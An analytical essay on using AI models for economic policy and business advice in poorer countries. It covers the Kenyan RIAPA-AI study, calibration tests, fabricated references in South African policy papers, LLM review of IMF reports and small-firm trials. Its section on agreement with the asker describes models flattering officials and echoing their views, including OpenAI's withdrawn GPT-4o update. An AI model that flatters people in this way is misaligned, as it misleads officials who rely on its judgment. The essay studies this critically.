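The drought case illustrates the study's biggest weakness: it largely treats RIAPA's output as the truth. The graders judged answers on economic sense and didn't require exact figures. But RIAPA-AI and the human modelers both used RIAPA, and when the plain model disagreed with it, as in the drought, the study counted that as the plain model's error. Nobody compared any of the answers with what happened in Kenya after a real shock. A perfect score means that RIAPA-AI used RIAPA properly and explained the results well. If RIAPA is wrong about how Kenyans respond to prices, RIAPA-AI's polished reports will repeat the error.

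IFPRI staff built RIAPA-AI, ran the study and supplied the human modelers. One of the three graders works at IFPRI, and another, Sherman Robinson, co-wrote the 2002 model on which RIAPA is based. These graders are well qualified to spot mistakes in a CGE analysis, but they may also prefer answers that resemble one. The study doesn't mention hiding the source of each answer from them, and even if it was hidden, they could easily tell a long report full of simulation results from a chatbot's reply. The paper has not had a formal external review.

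The comparison with the plain model was also uneven. Gemini 3 Pro got a single question about the shock's economic and household impact in Kenya, with no instruction to look for offsetting effects or name winners and losers, though the graders marked it on both. RIAPA-AI had extensive instructions written by IFPRI's economists, so some of its lead could come from those instructions rather than the equations. Researchers could test this by giving a plain model the same guidance, then adding the social accounting matrix, and seeing how much of the gap remains. Stronger models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro. But many officials would ask a short question like the one in the study, so the low scores are a fair warning about using a chatbot that way.

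The researchers built the scenarios around the inputs RIAPA accepts, so each one specified what changed and by how much. A finance minister is more likely to ask whether to cut the fuel subsidy this year, and someone then has to decide how far pump prices would rise, what the government would do with the savings and whether compensation would reach poor families. RIAPA can estimate the effects of those choices but not whether officials would manage to carry them out. Mukashov and colleagues accept that professional economists still need to check the scenarios, and are developing a tool to help users choose realistic numbers.

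The Kenyan data are from 2019, before the pandemic and the price shocks of 2022. Someone asking about this year's budget in a chat window can easily forget that the answer describes an older economy. IFPRI's economists sound more cautious in their own writing. *Double shock* (October 2026) used an economic model to estimate that El Niño weather and rising fuel and fertilizer prices could push nearly 756,000 more Kenyans into poverty under one scenario, and warned that the size and distribution of the effects were uncertain.

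RIAPA-AI made no mistakes in the 76 scenarios graded for correctness, but by the study's calculation its true success rate could be as low as 95.3 percent, or about one failure in 21. The study therefore can't support the promise on the project's web page, IFPRI's *RIAPA.AI*, to eliminate "the risk of logical hallucinations". The equations are fixed, but when the language model explains the results, only written instructions stop it from straying from them. Mukashov and colleagues recommend that people check the output before using it for important decisions.

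### Is the school claim a hallucination?

The study's main example of a hallucination comes from the scenarios on failed harvests, where the plain model wrote that rural families would start "pulling children out of school because parents can no longer afford fees". Mukashov and colleagues count this as a made-up claim that filled a gap in the analysis.

RIAPA's results can't show whether the claim is true. The inputs and results that the study describes cover production, prices, incomes, poverty and hunger, but not school attendance, so the claim didn't come from the simulation. The paper also cites no research on what Kenyan families do about schooling after a bad harvest. Still, it is at least plausible that a family that has lost part of its income would fall behind on school fees.

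The plain model still deserved criticism for presenting a possibility as a prediction, without evidence or an estimate of how many children would be affected. A careful adviser would have called it a risk and suggested checking attendance records from districts where earlier harvests failed. But an adviser that may discuss only what its equations contain cannot warn about effects outside them. If children do leave school during droughts, a ministry relying on RIAPA-AI could get an accurate report on prices and incomes and still not consider helping families with school fees.

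## Confident errors and weak checking in government

Officials often have little to judge a language model's answer by except how confident it sounds. Tests on local knowledge suggest that this is a poor guide, because models mostly sound no less confident about places they have little information about, though no test has properly measured this for the economic statistics of poor countries. Officials therefore have to catch errors by checking, and two incidents in South Africa show how easily even simple checks get skipped.

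### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident an adviser sounds and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 figures about each of two countries. For each country, it gives 90 percent confidence for 60 figures and 50 percent for the other 40.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right (well-documented country) | Right (poorly documented country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 18 |
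| 50% | 40 | 20 | 8 |

The model is perfectly calibrated for the first country, since 54 is 90 percent of 60 and 20 is half of 40. For the second, it is right only 30 percent of the time when it claims 90, and 20 percent of the time when it claims 50. The gaps are 60 and 30 points. Weighting them by the number of answers gives the calibration error:

(0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 30) = 48 points

The confidence levels are invented, but the totals of 74 and 26 correct answers are close to what leading models scored on British and African statistics.

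A well-calibrated model can still leave an official unable to tell which of its answers to check. For example, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence in every answer has no calibration error. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, which is how often a model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence carries no information would do this half the time.

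### Do models sound less sure about unfamiliar places?

The clearest test comes from India. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested models on general trivia questions in English, the same kind of questions translated into Marathi, and questions about local matters in the Marathi-speaking region. The models stated their confidence before answering. The table shows their calibration error in points.

| Model | General, in English | General, in Marathi | Local |
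|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 37.8 |

Translation made little difference to calibration, but local questions made it far worse. Local questions also reduced ranking almost to chance, with the models more confident in the right answer only 52 and 56 percent of the time. This resembles the Nigerian result that missing knowledge matters more than language.

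A larger test, *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It tested 21 models in 11 languages on 1,064 questions about local history, customs and language. Most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when their stated confidence was above 90 percent. The question writers tried many questions on commercial models and sometimes replaced those that were too easy, which makes the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. The test included no African languages and no official statistics.

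Models differ much more in how often they decline to answer.

| Model | Correct (%) | Non-committal (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 |

The best model for a ministry depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 15.6 fewer correct answers per hundred than GPT-5.5, but 21.5 fewer wrong ones. It is the better adviser of the two if a wrong answer does at least 0.73 times as much harm as a right one does good (15.6 ÷ 21.5). Gemini gave many more correct answers than Claude, so Claude would be preferable to it only if a wrong answer did about 3.6 times as much harm as a right one did good. An error could easily do that much harm if the figure goes straight into a budget, but not if an economist checks it first.

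A model's confidence can still be a less reliable guide to correctness in some languages than in others, at least in small models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models were more confident in the right answer 82 percent of the time in English, but only 60 percent in the African languages. Part of this gap arose because the questions were harder for the models in the African languages. Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness on the hardest English questions.

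Grimbly also calculated how many answers a user could accept by trusting a model's most confident ones and sending the rest to a person. To keep errors as rare as they were in English, the user could accept only 7.6 percent of the answers in African languages. If the models had been more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one, the share would have been 51 percent. A statistical correction cut the calibration error from 43 points to about 5 but left the 7.6 percent almost unchanged, because it lowered the models' confidence without changing which answers they were most confident in.

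In a less bleak result, *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found that a model's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy when it judged the mood of texts in Indonesian regional languages. But its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than in Indonesian, and judging mood requires few local facts. Calibration can also vary between neighboring countries. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which had models classify reports of violence, correcting the models' confidence reduced an error score by an average of 27 percent for Cameroon and 17 percent for Nigeria.

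The only study here that compares refusals country by country is weak. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, a small model released in 2024, for eight statistics about AI in each of 213 countries and territories. The model answered that it had no data in 44 percent of cases and gave a figure in 11 percent. Most of the other answers were general remarks. Many of the places with the most refusals were in Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, which would be the right pattern if the model has less information about them. However, the questions asked for 2025 values, which couldn't have been in its training data for any country. Eight questions per country are also very few, and Angola appears both among the 30 places with the most refusals and among the 20 with the most figures.

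There is therefore still no good measurement of whether current models sound less sure, or decline to answer more often, when asked about a poor country's economy. NaijaFacts could have provided one, but Afolabi and colleagues gave the models no way to express doubt. Repeating their Nigerian, British and American questions, but asking for a confidence level and allowing the models to decline, would largely fill this gap.

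Officials may misread a model's expressions of confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) mainly finds that people rely too much on confident wording. In the study, 11 percent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the finding about people doesn't depend on which model they use.

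### Why errors last longer where data are poor

When language models give wrong figures, the figures tend to be plausible, which makes them harder to spot than wildly wrong ones. According to the IMF's *StatGPT* (2026), ordinary chatbots often give official statistics that look reasonable but are incorrect. An article in the IMF's magazine, *F&D* (2025), reports that leading models couldn't accurately fill in a table of growth rates from the IMF's latest forecasts, even when they had the source. Most of the numbers were close, which the article describes as arguably more dangerous than being far off.

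In a rich country, officials can usually catch such an error by checking other figures. If a model gives the wrong figure for British inflation, an official can compare it with those from the statistics office, the central bank, private forecasters and the news. But suppose a finance ministry in a data-poor economy asks a model what share of the country's diesel the poorest fifth of households use, and the answer is 12 percent. The last household survey, which is eight years old, put the share at 7 percent. The model could be wrong, or diesel use could have changed since the survey, and the ministry has no third figure to help it decide which.

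Disagreement between official sources makes a model's errors harder to catch. If two official estimates of the same quantity are 10 percent apart, a checker will probably accept a model's figure that falls between them or just outside, even if it has no basis. If the ministry then publishes that figure, the next official who looks for a second source may find the ministry's own report and take it as confirmation.

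Specialists can catch errors without a second figure to compare against, because they know roughly what the number should be and how statisticians produced it. Poor countries have few such specialists, and the same few people may also be responsible for the budget, negotiations with lenders and the minister's speeches. Checking also takes time, and an official who has to finish a cabinet paper by the evening may use the time a chatbot saves to start the next paper rather than check the figures.

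This account of how errors survive rests on argument rather than measurement. To test it, researchers would have to plant or trace errors in real documents and record how long each one lasted, both in countries with good data and in countries with bad data.

### Agreement with the asker

A model can also repeat an official's mistake as advice. Training on human ratings can encourage this, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. A ministry could prompt this kind of agreement by writing, "We plan to end the diesel subsidy because it mostly benefits the rich. Is this sound?" Because the question includes both the conclusion and the reason for it, the model can answer just by elaborating on them.

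Agreement is worth little if it comes too easily. Suppose the ministry's views on such questions are right half the time. An independent adviser agrees with 80 percent of the correct views and 20 percent of the wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that the ministry is right rises from 50 percent to:

80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%

If a more agreeable adviser endorses 95 percent of correct views and 75 percent of wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that the ministry is right from 50 percent to only 56 percent (95 ÷ (95 + 75)). The ministry receives a well-written memo supporting its plan but learns almost nothing about whether the plan is right.

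There seems to be no test of how often current models give in to an official's stated view on economic questions about poor countries. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from the EconCausal test, in which false research findings often changed models' predictions. But a research finding is offered as evidence, which an adviser should take into account. Giving in to an unsupported opinion is a different failure, and it could happen more or less often.

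A model's agreement with an official's claim is probably most harmful when its training data contained little about the country. If the data included almost nothing about who buys diesel there, the claim in the question may be the most specific information available to the model, with few or no actual figures to compare it against.

### Fabricated references in South Africa

The best-documented cases of a government failing to check language model output come from South Africa in April 2026. They did not involve economic policy, and South Africa is comparatively data-rich.

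On 10 April, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment, after the Cabinet had approved it. The draft proposed a commission, an ethics board, a regulator and other new bodies, along with tax breaks and subsidies for private companies. News24 then reported that the reference list contained fictitious sources, according to Daily Investor. *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that at least 10 percent of the academic references were invented.

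The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after its publication. He said the most plausible explanation was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). He promised consequences for those responsible.

Four days later, the Department of Home Affairs suspended a senior official over similar references in its white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection, which the Cabinet had also approved. The department was due to suspend a second official the following Monday. News24 had alerted this department too, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). News24 found problems with 102 of the 148 references, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations*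 (2026).

Simple spot checks could have caught both problems. When 102 of 148 references are bad, checking three at random gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one bad one. The AI policy would have needed more checks, because only 10 percent of its references were invented. Three checks would miss the problem 73 percent of the time, and it takes 22 to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. At three minutes each, 22 checks take just over an hour, which is little time to spend on a national policy.

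The fake references don't prove that the policies were bad or that AI wrote them. DLA Piper reads them as a sign that AI generated the draft policy, but someone could have written the text and asked a chatbot only for the bibliography. Home Affairs said that the body of its white paper didn't cite the references, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1548*. If so, the list never supported the paper's arguments, and removing it didn't change them.

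These errors were the easiest kind to check, which is worrying for economic advice. Anyone with an internet connection can find out whether a cited article exists, but no such search can show whether removing a diesel subsidy would hurt the urban poor. If a fabricated reference can pass through a department and the Cabinet, a plausible but wrong estimate probably can too. Journalists found the problem in both cases, and it might have gone unnoticed in a country with fewer reporters who read policy documents.

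Most of the known changes afterwards were disciplinary or corrective. The communications department suspended two people while it investigated, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*. iAfrica reported that Home Affairs withdrew its reference list and hired two law firms, one for the disciplinary process and one to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. In September, Malatsi aimed to put a new AI policy before the Cabinet by March 2027, the end of the financial year, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.

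### Could a model do the checking?

A ministry with too few specialists might ask a second model to review its drafts. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, tested something close to this at the IMF. IMF staff review each member country's economy, usually every year, and write a report. The researchers gave OpenAI models 543 of these reports from 2016 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. Low-income countries were the subject of 126 reports.

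The models judged how well each report covered the links between the financial system and the wider economy. They rated the analysis, the assessment of risks and the resulting policy advice from 1 to 4, and answered 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report discussed financial risks from climate change. IMF economists had answered the same questions. The study therefore tests models as reviewers of economic writing, and doesn't show how well they would analyze an economy.

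A model's rating counted as accurate if it fell on the same side of 3 as the economists' rating. On the 2024 reports, GPT-4o was accurate 59 percent of the time, and the three more advanced models, o1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, were accurate between 71 and 75 percent of the time. The study's figures for o1 imply that the economists rated roughly 55 percent of those reports at 3 or above, so a reviewer that gave every report a 3 or higher would have been accurate about 55 percent of the time. The advanced models did clearly better than that, but GPT-4o did only slightly better.

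The models rated reports too highly. They gave higher average ratings than the economists in every income group and were especially unlikely to give low ones. Of the 2024 reports that the economists rated highly, o1 also rated about 92 percent highly. But the economists had marked down 29 percent of the reports that o1 rated highly. A ministry using such a reviewer would often approve weak drafts, though it would rarely reject good ones.

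GPT-5 was most generous toward the poorest countries. The economists rated reports on low-income countries 0.77 points lower than those on advanced economies, after adjusting for the year. GPT-5 rated them only 0.41 points lower, a difference of 0.36 points.

Ganum and Atashbar suggest several possible causes. The training text may be mostly neutral or positive, training models to be helpful may discourage criticism, or the models may give credit for mentioning a topic regardless of how well the report handles it. Economists may also grade reports against each other, while a model is given one at a time, in which case some of the "optimism" is only a different use of the scale. They didn't separate these explanations.

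The result could be consistent with the finding by Mahbub and colleagues that several models described the same charts less favorably when told they came from poorer countries. Rating a document is a different task from judging a country's prospects, so a model could be too pessimistic about Burundi's economy and still rate a report on it too highly.

The researchers also asked the models how confident they were in each answer. The table compares their average confidence with how often they agreed with the economists on the yes-or-no questions for 2024.

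| Model | Average confidence (%) | Agreement with economists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 81.3 |

These gaps are much smaller than those in the tests of local knowledge, probably because the models were given the full report and didn't need to recall anything. But averages can hide larger errors, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. Confidence was only slightly lower on open-ended questions, where the models' answers matched the economists' less often.

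The answers were also slightly unstable. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 again on a sample of 35 reports, 7 percent of its yes-or-no answers changed. An official who ran the review only once wouldn't know which answers might change. The study covered only OpenAI's models, all of which have since been replaced by stronger ones, so a current model may well be a stricter reviewer. Until someone repeats the test, a favorable review from a model is weak evidence that a draft is sound.

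### Guidelines for officials

Government guidelines and paid licenses for generative AI are rare in poorer countries, according to the World Bank. A license can give staff a common tool and let the ministry record how they use it. Without one, managers may not know which parts of a memo came from a free chatbot.

National AI policies don't necessarily fill this gap. DLA Piper lists Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few African countries that have adopted one. These policies usually set national goals and create bodies to regulate companies, as the South African draft did. An analyst preparing a budget note needs more specific guidance, such as whether a chatbot's figure may go into the note and who has to check it first.

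People also don't always follow rules. South Africa's draft policy called for "vigilant human oversight" of AI, but its drafters failed to check their own references. Checking takes time, and a manager can't tell from a finished memo whether anyone did it. Suspensions may make officials more careful, but they could also make them less willing to admit they used a chatbot, leaving the next reader with even less idea of what to check.

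## What happened when small firms took AI advice

When a ministry follows a chatbot's advice, researchers can rarely measure the effect on the country. Small firms are easier to study because researchers can give an AI advisor to hundreds of randomly chosen owners and compare their profits with other owners' a few weeks later. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first such trial in a developing country, which ran in Kenya from May to November 2023.

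### The Kenyan trial

The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses, including fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. Profits averaged about 19,550 shillings (roughly $120) a month. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so the results may not hold for older or less educated traders.

After three rounds of surveys, 322 randomly chosen owners got free use of a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to advise Kenyans with limited resources. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, it was meant to suggest relatives or a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number for more about one. The researchers warned owners that some advice might be wrong.

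The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization (ILO), which served as a placebo. The researchers expected hardly anyone to read the guides, but giving both groups some help meant that neither had more reason than the other to report good results. Low-effort training has a poor record in Kenya. *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Mehmood, 2024) reports disappointing results from a test of text-message business lessons on 4,700 owners. About 38 percent of this trial's control group already used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the trial measured what the AI assistant added to the tools owners already had.

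Four more surveys followed over two months, and 97 percent of owners completed all four. The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary between businesses. They had announced in advance that they would compare businesses above and below the median for past performance.

| Group | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
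|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No detectable change |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |
| Gap between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

The average is close to zero because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives slightly different figures: a loss of nearly 10 percent, a possible gain of over 15 percent and a gap of over 0.20 standard deviations.

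The weaker businesses' loss may be larger than 8 percent. One standard deviation of monthly profit in the control group was about 27,900 shillings. If profits fell in line with the index, by 0.09 standard deviations, the weaker businesses lost about 0.09 × 27,900 = 2,500 shillings a month. That is almost 10 percent of the average control business's profit of 25,700 shillings, and weaker businesses presumably earned less than that.

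In earlier experiments, mostly in richer countries, AI had helped the least productive workers most. But participants in those experiments had a specific task, such as writing a press release or answering a customer, while the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which suggestions to follow.

### What two owners asked and chose

One owner in the weaker half sold milk and was losing customers after passing on a supplier's price increase. The assistant offered five ideas: explain the increase, add small extras, stress the milk's quality, ask customers for patience, or offer flexible prices. The owner typed "5" for flexible prices and got five more ideas, including a free liter with every ten, "buy one get one free" offers, and payment plans for trusted regulars. The assistant never asked what the milk cost or how much the owner earned per liter, although its instructions were to learn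 about the business first.

The same owner then asked what else to sell. The owner chose other dairy products from a list that included tea, cereal and bread, but later reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. Yogurt had failed too. The assistant then suggested options including cheese making, home delivery and milk-based desserts, and the owner chose desserts. The owner never challenged a suggestion in the exchange before choosing it.

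An owner in the stronger half ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, with several competitors nearby. The assistant's first suggestions were just as generic: an unusual menu, better service, a loyalty program, community events and cleanliness. But this owner objected that special dishes would cost more to make and that the customers had low or middle incomes. The assistant then suggested cheap local ingredients and paper punch cards. The owner tried one special meal, found the returns "quite fair", and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The assistant advised adding one dish at a time and asking customers for feedback. The owner replied that many customers were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not reflect what regulars wanted.

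The fast-food owner supplied the local knowledge that the assistant lacked. Other strong performers described changes that fitted their situation. One got advice on coping with power cuts, now uses solar power during blackouts, and has added a small salon to an internet café. But the researchers chose which conversations to publish, so these cases can illustrate their explanation but not prove it.

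### Why the researchers changed their explanation

In February 2024, Otis and colleagues argued instead that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. One owner's shop was going bankrupt, for instance, while another owner wanted to expand a thriving cereal shop. To measure difficulty, the researchers compared the wording of each question with two example questions, one from a business in serious trouble and one from a business with few problems. Weaker owners' questions were more like the first by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.47, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. It was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, such as one that counted each message separately.

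Later that year, Otis and colleagues replaced this explanation with one about how owners selected and carried out the advice. They don't say outright why they dropped the earlier explanation, but their new tests gave it little support. They trained a program on most owners' questions and had it guess whether each remaining owner came from the weaker or stronger half. It was right 49 percent of the time, worse than the 52 percent it would have scored by always guessing the larger group. It did no better with the assistant's replies. The two halves also asked about similar topics and received similar amounts of advice.

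Owners who used the assistant described somewhat different changes to their businesses from owners who did not. A program that classified owners from these descriptions correctly identified whether they had used the assistant 62 percent of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 50.5 percent of the time. Strong owners with the assistant used 20 percent more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than strong owners without it, which suggests they made more specific changes. Weak owners with the assistant were more likely to mention discounts or advertising.

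The new explanation fits the evidence better, but it is still an interpretation made after seeing the data. The guessing test was small, and its 95 percent interval, from 42 to 58 percent, does not rule out modest differences in the questions. Weaker owners might also have recognized the better ideas but lacked the money to carry them out. Solar panels, for example, require savings that a discount does not. If money was the obstacle, training owners to judge advice would do little good. Researchers could separate the effects of judgment and money by randomly giving some owners help in choosing between suggestions and others a small grant.

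### Discounts on thin margins

Otis and colleagues report how often owners mentioned discounts or advertising. The table shows the percentages, after adjustment for how much each owner wrote.

| | With business guide (%) | With AI assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41 | 53 |
| Stronger half | 55 | 50 |

Weaker owners with access to the assistant offered discounts and advertised about as much as stronger owners without it. These tactics therefore can't be bad for every business, and may even be common among successful ones. The problem may be that weaker businesses lacked the margins or potential new customers to make them profitable.

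Whether the milk seller gains from giving away milk to increase sales depends on the profit margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a liter costs the seller 50 shillings and sells for 60. Ten liters bring a profit of 100 shillings. Adding a free liter cuts the profit to 600 − 550 = 50 shillings, so bulk sales would have to double to make up for it. "Buy one get one free" would lose 40 shillings on every pair. If the milk cost the seller only 20 shillings a liter, the free liter would reduce the profit on ten liters from 400 shillings to 380, and a small rise in sales could cover that. A suggestion that is sensible for a business with a wide margin can therefore ruin one whose supplier has just raised prices.

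In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers write that discounts and advertising often cut into margins and raised costs without bringing in enough new business. Their paper argues more cautiously that revenue and profit will fall if these measures fail to increase sales. It doesn't show that the owners who cut prices were the ones who lost money.

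Informal credit is another danger. A coffee vendor in the trial told the assistant that "the number of debtors is alarming" and asked how to refuse credit politely, but the assistant suggested that the milk seller offer payment plans to struggling regulars. In the example above, one unpaid liter cancels the profit on five others. The seller must also pay the supplier while waiting for customers to pay.

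In the trial's surveys, owners reported how much money they had collected from customers, so a sale on credit didn't count as revenue until the customer paid. If the assistant led some owners to sell more on credit, part of their measured loss could be money customers still owed them at the end of the two months. The researchers didn't report how much customers owed.

### How far to trust the split

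Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. Otis and colleagues limited this risk by registering three comparisons in advance: past performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only past performance showed a clear difference. If the assistant affected the higher- and lower-performing halves equally, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, after correcting for the three comparisons.

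The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. This evidence is too weak to justify promising successful firms 15 percent more profit. The researchers had also registered analyses on a scale closer to percentage changes, which gave weaker results. They rejected that scale because businesses reporting zero revenue or profit distorted it. Their objection is reasonable, but the finding still depends partly on measuring performance in shillings.

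Two months is a short time to judge a business, because owners might learn to use the assistant better or a new product might take longer to become profitable. Some of the stronger firms' gains could also have come at the expense of competitors outside the trial, in which case the local economy gained less than the owners did.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is far behind current models. A newer model might ask the milk seller about costs before suggesting a discount. But if owners mainly struggle to choose among suggestions, a stronger model that still offers five options and leaves the choice to them might fix only part of the problem. In *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, Klinger (2024) compares the Kenyan assistant to a brainstorming engine, which suits people who can already filter ideas. Klinger, who works on a different assistant, also mentions forthcoming research by Otis in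 which an assistant with another design produced quite different results for similar owners.

### Newer trials

Several newer trials could show whether better models or more support change the outcome, though their registrations don't yet include results. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala that gives a random half of the entrepreneurs a customized language model to help them understand their customers and increase demand. Several later surveys track the entrepreneurs' practices and performance. The tool has a narrower job than the Kenyan assistant had, so owners may have fewer unsuitable suggestions to sift through.

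*The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) covers unregistered businesses that many surveys miss. Owners get digital tools and messages that compare their firm with others in the industry, partly to correct overconfidence. An owner who learns that competitors already work on thin margins might reconsider cutting prices. The final survey is due in 2027. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), from a team led by a researcher in Chile, tests a short online course that introduces generative AI and teaches marketing, inventory management and other business practices. It comes closest to testing whether training can give owners the judgment they lack. By comparison, the Kenyan owners had only about five minutes of instruction.

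One positive result comes from Colombia, where coffee farmers used an AI business coach called MAIA. According to MAIA's *AI business coaching*, an evaluation commissioned by the ILO found that the share of surveyed farmers with a formally registered business rose from 2 to 17 percent, and 55 percent reported making changes the coach had recommended. The rise in registration is large for a step that owners often put off, but the evaluation compared farmers before and after, without a control group, so a registration drive or a new rule could have contributed to it. Registration also brings costs, such as taxes, and doesn't necessarily raise profits.

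In rural Rwanda, the charity GiveDirectly offered a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to 832 people living in extreme poverty, alongside one-time cash transfers of about $1,000. They sent 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, about 25 for each person offered it, according to GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*. Some asked how to spend the transfer or run a business, but they soon moved on to other matters, such as family conflicts. Very poor people will use such a tool, but the message counts don't measure whether it made them better off. In Kenya, the weaker business owners sent the assistant slightly more messages than the stronger ones and still did worse.

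### Farmers as firms

Smallholders run businesses too, and they need advice on what to plant, what to spend on fertilizer and when to sell. In Nigeria, one government extension agent may advise 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, according to the World Bank. India has about one agent for every 5,000 farmers, although national guidelines call for one for every 400 to 1,100, depending on the region. The advice is also often written for an average farmer in an average season.

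Modern advisory platforms are designed to tailor advice to a single plot. Suppose a farmer calls and asks when to fertilize maize. In the World Bank's outline of such a platform, software turns the speech into text and translates it if necessary. The platform looks up the farmer's crop and location and combines them with weather forecasts, satellite images and soil records. It also retrieves relevant passages from a collection of vetted farming advice. A language model writes an answer from this material, and other software translates it back and reads it aloud, so the farmer doesn't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

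The World Bank cites large benefits from personalized advice, but the evidence behind them varies in quality.

| Service | Type of evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Agronomist, seven African countries | Users compared with neighbors who didn't use it | Yields 1.4 to 1.9 times as high |
| NextGen Agroadvisory, Ethiopia | Plot-specific fertilizer advice in place of standard recommendations | Wheat yields up 38% |
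| Ama Krushi, Odisha, India | Randomized evaluation | Larger harvests, less severe crop loss, benefits 9 to 15 times the cost |

Virtual Agronomist's results are the most impressive and among the hardest to interpret. Early assessments found that its users' profits were 2.7 to 4.7 times as high as before, but good rain or higher crop prices can raise profits without any advice. Comparing users with their neighbors has a different weakness, because farmers chose whether to join. The World Bank warns that those who did may have been better managers or had more money for supplies. For example, if users' yields were 1.3 times their neighbors' before they joined and 1.4 times afterwards, the advice added only about 8 percent (1.4 ÷ 1.3 = 1.08).

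The Odisha trial avoids the problem of self-selection, but it isn't evidence about chatbots, because Ama Krushi began in 2018 as a phone and voice service and added AI later. Its benefit-cost ratio is high partly because the service costs as little as $0.15 per farmer a year. If that cost applies, a benefit 9 to 15 times as large is only $1.35 to $2.25 per farmer a year. That is an excellent return for a government serving more than seven million farmers, but it is too little to lift a family out of poverty.

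Popularity is even weaker evidence. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five AI advisors in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a study of 800 farmers, the services scored about 60 on a scale from −100 to 100 that measures how willing users are to recommend a product. Farmers can tell right away whether an answer is clear and polite, but they may not know until the harvest whether it was correct.

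### When the soil decides

Farm advice can require less judgment from the user than advice to shops, because a platform with good soil data can recommend one dose of fertilizer instead of listing five ideas. Without such data, models tend to give vague advice. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) cites the example of telling farmers to apply fertilizer "appropriately". A useful answer would specify 120 kilograms of urea per hectare, 21 and 45 days after transplanting.

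But a precise answer is also more dangerous if it is wrong. According to the World Bank, sound guidance for Kenya's Great Rift Valley may be harmful on the river plains of Bihar. Too much pesticide can poison a family or its land, and planting a few weeks too early or late can leave a household without food for the year. A farmer who knows the plot well may notice an odd planting date, but an incorrect dose of an unfamiliar chemical is much harder to spot.

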